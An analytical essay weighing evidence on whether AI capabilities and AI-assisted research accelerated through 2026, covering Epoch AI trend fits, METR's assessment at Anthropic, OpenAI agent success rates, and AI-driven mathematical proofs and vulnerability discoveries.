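Two lines nearly always fit past data better than one, so a better fit alone doesn't show that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) instead tested how well different curves predicted models not yet released.

The study used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure as a function of time in years.

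| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt |
| Separate lines for models with and without reasoning | a + bt for each group |
| A line with at most one bend | a + bt, with b free to change once |
| Slowly accelerating curve | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

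For the line with at most one bend, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to decide whether to include the bend and where to put it. With n data points, k fitted parameters and a total squared error of S, the BIC is

n × ln(S/n) + k × ln n

and the lowest value wins. A bend adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope. With 20 models, that raises the BIC by 2 × ln 20, or 6, so the bend has to reduce the squared error by at least 26% to be worth including.

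To compare the eight curves, the researchers fitted each one to the early data, measured its error over the next six months, added one more model, and repeated the process. They also dropped data points to see whether a different curve would predict best. In one version of the data, they filled in the days between record-setting models, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress.

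On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the best predictions overall came from fitting separate lines to models with and without reasoning, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The study therefore supports a speed-up in 2024, but it doesn't show whether progress has been steady since or is still accelerating. Over five years, a straight line and a hyperbola would give very different forecasts.

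A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on that benchmark and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't targeted in their recent reinforcement learning. The data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a bend. If there really was no bend, that suggests a narrower speed-up, since the three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

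An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that growth in the ECI rose by 90% in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October. The April date is still compatible with reasoning models having caused a jump in ECI scores in September, because the analysis fitted a bent line, which can change slope but can't jump. To reach the higher scores that follow a jump, such a line has to steepen before the jump happens. For example, the two lines in Epoch AI's later analysis meet in February 2024 when extended backward.

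### Converting index points into time horizons

A rough rule dating from the ECI's launch is that a 5-point increase in the index goes with one doubling of METR's time horizon. The rule is based on models that have both scores and does not follow from how either score is calculated. It should work about equally well for the 50% and 80% horizons, since they have grown at similar rates.

The rule is somewhat out of date. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 23.8 points apart on the ECI. Their 50% time horizons are 4.7 doublings apart on METR's original tasks and 5.9 doublings apart on the revised tasks, which works out to 5.1 and 4.0 ECI points per doubling. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months under the old rule and every 3.4 months using the revised tasks' figure.

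The rule also works better for trends than for individual models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150, but Opus 4.5's horizon is about 50% longer. METR's tasks are mostly software, and a May 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's page for Alexander Barry found that Claude models tend to do better on software than expected from their overall scores.

Applying the rule to today's best models means extrapolating beyond the data behind it. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155 and a 12-hour time horizon, which is already near the limit of METR's tasks. GPT-6 Astra's ECI is 11 points higher, which implies a horizon of about 55 hours at 5 points per doubling, or about 80 hours at 4. The choice between these ratios matters far more over five years, when another 70 points would multiply the horizon by about 16,000 at 5 points per doubling and by 185,000 at 4. Nobody knows whether any fixed ratio will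 hold that long.

### Could the benchmarks have produced the bend?

Epoch AI treats the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That depends on using a logistic curve, a modeling convention that counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A differently shaped curve would leave the ranking of models mostly unchanged but alter the distances between them, which are the basis for claims about acceleration.

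Capability in this framework also differs from average accuracy. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss questions with different slopes. Suppose one model scores 60% on ARC-AGI and 40% on WeirdML, and another does the reverse. Both average 50%, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so it counts for more. If the two benchmarks are equally noisy, the model that did better on ARC-AGI gets a capability estimate about two points higher.

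A more serious problem is that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of their day. Many of the tests introduced around 2024 concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Adding them to the index could tilt its measure of general capability toward whatever the newest models do best. Newer benchmarks also tend to have steeper slopes. If the fitting process underestimates those slopes, part of the rapid rise in scores will be wrongly attributed to a rise in capability, and steady progress will appear to accelerate.

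METR's chart could have the same fault, because it combines very short tasks with longer ones that may separate models more sharply. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis suggests that part of the growth in 2023 and 2024 came from the scale. If both measures changed their mix of tasks at about the same level of ability, the fact that they bend in the same year is weaker evidence than it seems.

How well one number describes capability also depends on who takes the tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* added human results, found that no single scale could fit both people and models, and used four scales instead. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. The ECI works because language models resemble one another, so an ECI score can't be read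 as human level.

The size of the bend is the best evidence that it is not an artifact. The ECI already estimates a slope for each benchmark, so steeper benchmarks distort the trend only to the extent that those estimates are wrong. If the newer benchmarks were a third steeper than estimated, the true rate would be 10.5 points a year instead of 14, still well above the earlier 6. They would have to be more than twice as steep as estimated to remove the speed-up entirely. The mathematics index also bends, which a shift in the ECI from general knowledge toward mathematics can't explain, although the harder problems in the mathematics index are also newer.

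The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew faster in 2025 than in 2024, which also suggests that AI progress accelerated. Changes in test questions could not have caused this faster growth, though better products and more salespeople could have. Barry, who wrote the acceleration study with Jean-Stanislas Denain, considers the evidence "pretty conclusive", according to *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*. That seems right for programming and mathematics, but the ratio of 14 to 6 depends on the scale and could easily be lower. A more certain answer would need tests that cover models from both 2023 and 2026, and Epoch AI names the shortage of such tests as the main limit on its analysis.

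## Records from inside AI companies

Public benchmark scores can show that models have improved faster since 2024, but not whether AI contributed to the speedup. AI companies hold the best evidence on this in their scores for unreleased models, computing budgets, and logs of the work researchers give to AI agents. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic showed METR some of these records, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a few of theirs. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. At OpenAI, however, agents still often fail at ordinary research tasks.

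### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's investigation ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and occupied roughly 2.5 full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data. thezvi, quoting the report, lists what METR saw: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

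METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. The conclusions did depend on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. But he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

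The main published result uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also considered the unpublished evidence, judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised by 1.3× or 3×.

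A few recent models strongly affect the result. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7× with its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR got a higher figure because it added newer models. The choice of method matters even more. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1× to 2.9×, so the benchmark scores alone don't rule out a small acceleration.

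METR estimated that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic removed some material, including the reasons for the 80% estimate, so outsiders have to take that figure largely on trust.

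Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to CNA, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR also found no shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would clearly prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this last finding, however, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

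The exact size of the acceleration matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules tied to what its models can do, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research and when automation is a plausible cause of the speedup (Ajeya Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks it has already done so.

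Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have been close to the threshold of a factor of 2 since the summer. In August, it said in a public report that it had not yet reached that threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The measurements are too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic has reached a factor of 2 when the estimates are this close to it.

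### Rising inputs and catching up

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a different explanation, according to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*. They tentatively attribute much of the speed-up to inputs, such as spending, that were themselves growing faster, and they don't settle what part AI played. David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, were also skeptical. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* summarizes the skeptics' objections that the public evidence is thin and that Anthropic's spending on computation seems to be growing faster than its models' capabilities.

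METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because its confident statement covers only that compute, and a developer also pays for experiments, staff, training data and reinforcement learning tasks. But high spending alone can't explain an acceleration. If AECI scores rise by a fixed number of points each time inputs double, steady percentage growth in inputs adds the same number of points each year. Anthropic's spending on computation has grown about 4× a year since 2023. Inputs growing at that rate would have had to speed up to about 14× a year to make scores rise 1.9 times as fast. Such a temporary surge is possible at a company whose revenue grew nearly 12-fold in 2025, but it would have to appear in Anthropic's accounts.

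The two explanations also overlap, because part of a developer's computing bill pays for the AI agents that its researchers use. An economist would count that money as an input, while METR would count the resulting work as a contribution from AI.

A third possibility is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier because a follower can copy methods that already work. Naam argues that this accounts for much of Anthropic's public gains. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9× to 1.4×. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons METR gave for the difference. Anthropic's earlier models may have been scored too low, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do.

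Epoch AI's public scores suggest that some of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with other companies. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind Gemini 3 Pro. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was roughly level with the best models from other companies. It scored 12.5 points more than Opus 4.5, while the record had risen by 9.4, so about a quarter of Anthropic's gain came from closing the gap. The scores have margins of error of 2 or 3 points, so the fraction could easily be half or double that. Still, 1.4× is probably a better estimate for the frontier as a whole than 1.9×. The record public score rose at a similar ratio, about 1.5 times as fast after Gemini 3 Pro as before it.

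According to Infobae, METR acknowledges that progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, could also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look impressive. The same problem affects OpenAI's pretraining loss, which fell fast in 2026 after a long pause.

Companies already hold most of the data that could separate these explanations. Comparing the growth rate of each input before and after October 2025 would test Imas and Garicano's account. Monthly measurements of the compute Anthropic needed to reach a fixed level of performance would show whether its methods were improving faster. Catching up should stop helping once Anthropic reaches the frontier, so another year of AECI growth at the present rate, while Anthropic is level with its competitors or ahead of them, would rule out catching up as the main cause.

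AI's own share is harder to measure because researchers' use of AI grew at the same time as everything else. A company could give randomly chosen teams an older model for a few weeks and compare how much each team achieved, but teams share discoveries, so those with the older model would still benefit from the others' work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) lists measurements that companies could publish, and calculates from existing data that the feedback from AI to AI research is growing but can't yet sustain itself. METR saw several of the relevant records, including headcounts, computing budgets and efficiency, so its judgment carries more weight than an analysis of public data, even though some evidence was missing.

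### How often agents finish real research tasks

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about what its agents do each day. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents were still working fewer hours than people. Agent-workdays measure how long agents run, including time that produces nothing useful.

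Researchers at OpenAI were using agents at every stage of their work, though seldom for high-level planning. They were also running more experiments, and the number per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI noted that available computing power grew over the same period, so agents may not explain all of the increase. Traffic fell on an internal help channel where researchers used to ask colleagues about technical problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, and one team stopped holding its human-staffed support sessions.

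In November, OpenAI updated its estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without human help.

| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Unlike METR's time horizons, these figures are based on tasks from researchers' daily work, where requests can be vague and tools can break. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, while METR timed people on most of its tasks. METR also gives every model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. They have been choosing more complex and longer-running work as the models improve. If tasks of a given length also became harder, the models improved more than the table shows.

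Agents' success rate depends greatly on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. The average over all tasks can therefore rise just because researchers delegate more monitoring.

METR's success curve can convert OpenAI's percentages into rough time horizons. If the tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, the curve has a steepness of 0.66 for the October results and 1 for the March results.

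| Success rate | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. On METR's tests, the two horizons have grown at similar rates. The 80% figures here are less certain because they are extrapolated from long tasks to short ones, but they suggest that agents got much better at hard tasks without becoming much more reliable on easy ones.

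### Minutes or hours?

Ramez Naam reached a similar result from OpenAI's fuller data and from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward because some requests were ambiguous or impossible and some failures came from faulty tools.

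Naam compares these numbers with 80% time horizons predicted from models' index scores, using the rule that a 5-point increase corresponds to one doubling. The predicted horizons, between about six and nine hours, are 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a widely read forecast of rapid progress toward superhuman AI, predicted tasks more than 100 times as long as the tasks agents handle in practice. The 80% horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied, so Naam concludes that the gap is widening.

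The figures are low partly because they use an 80% success threshold. At 50% success, OpenAI's agents manage tasks of more than two hours, which is still far below what benchmarks suggest. GPT-6 Astra's ECI score implies a 50% horizon of roughly 55 to 80 hours on METR's kind of task, 25 to 36 times as long. If the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks kept doubling every five months, it would take about two years to reach that level.

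Some of the gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. OpenAI's researchers know their own projects, unlike the newcomers METR timed, and Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of ten. Removing that full factor from Naam's figures leaves a gap of only three or four times, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain. Benchmark estimates would then be too high for planning how a company can use its agents, but that would not mean METR had mismeasured its own tasks.

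Failures unrelated to task length also lower the 80% horizon. If 15% of October's requests were impossible to fulfill regardless of length, excluding them would raise the success rates to 54% and 41%, and the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 33 minutes instead of 16. That is still under an hour, so this kind of correction is too small to make the result match the forecasts.

Naam's evidence is more relevant to whether agents can replace researchers than to how much agents help them. Agents that fail more often than they succeed can still speed up a company's research considerably. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time at a task that takes a researcher four hours, and writing the instructions and checking the result takes half an hour. If the researcher has to start again by hand after every failure, the average time is 0.5 + 0.6 × 4, or 2.9 hours, which is 1.4 times as fast.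 If a failed attempt still leaves half of the work done, the average falls to 1.7 hours, or 2.4 times as fast. The researcher can also do something else while the agent runs.

### Measuring the speed-up of a researcher

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Claude writes much of that code while the engineer directs and reviews the work. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their quality.

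Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that it reveals a lot. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original time-horizon paper, assumes that code written today is as good as code written before 2025 and no more verbose. Under that assumption, coding agents alone increase a researcher's total output by more than 2× in every economic model in the note. Other researchers at METR disagree.

In a simple example, a researcher spends half their time on code and half on everything else. If research needed the two in fixed proportions, even instant coding could at most double the amount of research, and therefore of code. An eightfold increase in code means researchers have found ways of working that use more code relative to other work. In a standard economic model called Cobb-Douglas, research output in this example is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of other work, and the best division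 of time stays half and half. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by the square root of 8, or 2.8.

The result depends on how much the extra code accomplishes. If AI uses twice as many lines as a person for the same purpose, the effective increase in code is fourfold, and output doubles. If it uses four times as many, output rises by only 1.4×. A reader who commented on Kwa's note also reported that cheaper code lets people try more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before. In that case, most of the additional code would test ideas that fail.

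Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and individual gains differ from the company's gain. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

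In a separate survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3× as valuable in March 2025 and 2× as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5× by March 2027. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects its employees were more cautious because they know how badly people have misjudged such gains before. Its early look at respondents' published work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

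OpenAI asked a more concrete question, about what researchers would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. This is still an opinion, but people probably answer more carefully when asked about giving up colleagues than when asked for a multiple.

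The misjudgment METR's employees had in mind came from a randomized trial in spring 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Those models are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. The programmers' mistaken belief is a better reason to doubt the 12× figure from Anthropic's polls.

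METR started a second trial to see how the effect had changed, but could not complete it as planned because programmers had come to rely on AI so much that they wouldn't work without it (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). This probably biases the results downward. Suppose AI makes half of a programmer's tasks three times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If the programmer refuses to do the first half without AI, only the other half enters the trial, and researchers will find no speed-up. Some posts reported that the second trial found an 18% gain in productivity, but METR considered the data too compromised for a reliable result.

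METR's expenditure-horizon test on the NanoGPT speedrun doesn't rely on counts of code or people's opinions of their own productivity. It shows that AI could make small algorithmic improvements on its own, but because the models worked without researchers, it doesn't measure how much faster a researcher works with AI's help.

### From one task to progress as a whole

A large speed-up on one task produces a smaller speed-up in a researcher's overall work, and a still smaller one in AI progress. Cotra works backward from the overall acceleration to how much faster researchers would have to work to produce it. Researchers find better algorithms, but progress also comes from training compute, which their work doesn't directly increase. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, doubling the labor multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by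 only about 1.4, the square root of 2.

Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, as estimated earlier, and researchers start producing code eight times as fast. In the Cobb-Douglas case above, this multiplies their total output by 2.8. If computing power for experiments stays the same, algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast, which is the square root of 2.8. Efficiency then grows by 3^1.7, or about 6.3×, in a year instead of 3×, and effective compute grows by about 32× instead of 15×. Overall progress is therefore about 30% faster on a logarithmic scale, which is the relevant one for the ECI.

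The same steps in reverse show how much faster researchers would have to work to produce different overall accelerations.

| Acceleration of overall progress | Acceleration of algorithmic progress | Speed-up of researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.7× | 3× |
| 1.4× | 2.0× | 4× |
| 1.9× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 3× | 5.9× | 35× |

Cotra's own calculation gives a speed-up of 4× to 9× when progress first doubles. The speed-up then has to rise, because faster researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and later ones take more effort. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work about 10 times as fast as they would without AI, and calls this surprisingly close to the 12× from the staff polls. METR gives those polls little weight, so the agreement adds little support.

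Most of the other measures point to a smaller effect. OpenAI's question about headcount implies 1.7×, METR's survey 2×, and the code counts perhaps 3×. By the same steps, these figures imply that AI raises the overall rate of progress by only 10% to 30%. They don't include Anthropic's newest internal models, which may help much more. The square-root assumption could also understate the effect if AI helps researchers design experiments that need less computing power. But OpenAI expects the overall rate of progress to rise less than its measures of researchers' activity.

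The estimates are easier to reconcile if the acceleration at the frontier is closer to 1.4× than 1.9×. If AI is responsible for 80% of that acceleration, it accounts for about 1.3×, which requires researchers to work about three times as fast. That matches the gain from the code counts, although the inputs are so rough that the match could be a coincidence.

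## Discoveries, accepted work and jobs

If AI has sped up research inside AI companies, outsiders should eventually see some of the results. They can check a proof by computer, count the security flaws that software makers disclose, or see whether a software project would accept a piece of code. In 2026, the numbers of new proofs and known security flaws grew enormously, but there was still much less evidence about ordinary work.

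### METR's search for a break in January 2026

In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush plotted 22 public series of discoveries for METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026). They looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might become visible. They counted all discoveries, whether or not AI was involved, because AI may find things that people would have found anyway. AI agents gathered and analyzed the data, and Cunningham and Rush call their observations very loose.

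The clearest break in trend was in computer security. The table covers cURL (a program for transferring data), OpenSSL (which encrypts internet connections) and two larger sources of software. The fourth column assumes that disclosures continue at the same pace for the rest of the year.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly rate relative to 2025 | Marked as found with AI in 2026 |
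|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8× | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11× | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8× | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5× | 26 |

Most of the extra flaws in cURL were minor, but the number rated above "low" rose from 2 to 14. The share of flaws that AI is credited with finding ranges from nearly half at OpenSSL to about 1% at Microsoft. People who report a flaw don't have to say what tools they used, so the lower figures probably miss a lot of AI use.

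Cunningham and Rush thought that discovery in mathematics had probably sped up. Authors posted 743 combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. But more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (June 2026) found that papers did not seem to contain more theorems, tables or figures than before, and that output per author had grown mostly because papers had more coauthors.

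Counts of solved problems are harder to inflate when the list was drawn up in advance. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100 open problems, of which people solved 13 between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the first seven and a half months of 2026, two more were solved, along with half of a third. AI was responsible for one of the two and for the half. If solutions arrive at random at the earlier rate, there would be three or more in a period that long about one time in nine. METR rightly called the evidence from such lists weak.

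Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in seven measures of progress in algorithms. The chess program Stockfish, for example, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. Some of the measures could hardly have shown an acceleration yet. Gurobi, which sells optimization software, reports its gains once a year, most recently for 2025.

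One of the seven series ended within three months. It tracks the best known value of ω, where the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. Mathematicians had spent decades lowering that value, but six improvements after 2010 had moved it by only 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October, an OpenAI model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as those six together. In November, OpenAI proved that no lower value is possible.

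### The results of autumn 2026

In August, OpenAI published ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal version of its Astra model found them using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. In September, a much larger effort tackled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The system found a case in which they do not. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the work took 88 hours, plus another 17 to write the proof in a form a computer could check.

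On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 math problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them, using roughly three hours of computation per result. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

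One of the computer-checked results was a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades.

Harder results followed in November. Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, and then on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. As the table grows, both become sums of a huge number of products. The determinant has a shortcut, but the new proofs rule out an efficient one for the permanent.

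Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives the bound in Anthropic's version. For an n × n table, any method that uses only additions and multiplications needs at least about

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is a positive constant. An efficient method would need at most n^k steps for some fixed k, which is the same as 2^(k × log n). Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n, no such method exists. P versus NP, the more famous question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve, remains open.

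The next day, OpenAI settled two central questions about linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under limits such as budgets or capacities. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners. OpenAI found a counterexample, so no version of the method that visits only exact corners can be fast in every case. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI also found a different algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the data contain.

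Kalai (2026) notes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI resolved two of his old problems on the same day. He had led open online collaborations on both, one in 2010 and the other in 2015 and 2016, without solving either.

### Why the results came in a burst

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI said in September it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but did not name them. Going from ten published results in August to 372 in October would imply a doubling time of less than two weeks, but this reflects when OpenAI chose to publish more than how fast its models improved.

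Steady improvement can also produce a sudden jump in solved problems. Suppose a model's odds of solving each of 4,000 equally hard problems start at 1 to 1,000 and rise tenfold every six months. It solves about 4 at first, 40 after six months and 360 after a year. IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026) describes such a change on one problem. Tom Verhoeff, a mathematician at Eindhoven, asked a model in March to solve a conjecture from 1965 on its own and got nothing useful. In September, Claude Opus 5.5 found the main ideas of a short proof within a few hours.

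Some problems had also stayed open because nobody had tried persistently enough. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in under an hour, with a proof that the mathematician Thomas Bloom thinks people could have found in the 1980s. Bloom suspects that they tried the obvious approach, saw it fail and moved on, whereas the model kept trying small variations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. He thinks only a small proportion of open problems are like this. If so, solutions should become rarer once models have worked through those problems.

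The November results are evidence that this explanation is incomplete. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says he had never expected a lower limit on ω above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Several of that week's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with more than two dimensions), according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. A new method like this can solve several problems at once, so discoveries come in clusters whether people or computers make them.

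Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off, but Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), tells readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. A month earlier, though, Fortnow had given up predicting what AI would prove next.

### Many more known flaws, slightly more exploited ones

By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database listed as many software flaws for 2026 as for all of 2025, according to METR. That is about 1.7 times the 2025 pace. METR suggests that discoveries of flaws may have risen faster than other discoveries simply because people spent so much money looking for them. In April, for example, Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing flaws.

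The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly. The security firm VulnCheck, which METR quotes, found that known flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months, while exploited ones rose only 10%. The exploited share fell by about a quarter. Attackers often start using a flaw months after its disclosure, so the number of exploited flaws may still catch up.

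Neither count measures damage, because one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than hundreds in obscure ones. In October, someone leaked a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, a day before the fix was ready. In *AI #191*, the blogger thezvi called it probably the worst day for cybersecurity so far. A week later, thezvi wrote in *AI #192* that there had been no major damage because well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important break-ins. Up to late October, AI had helped people find far more flaws without a comparable rise in visible harm, but this could change quickly.

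### Would anyone accept the code?

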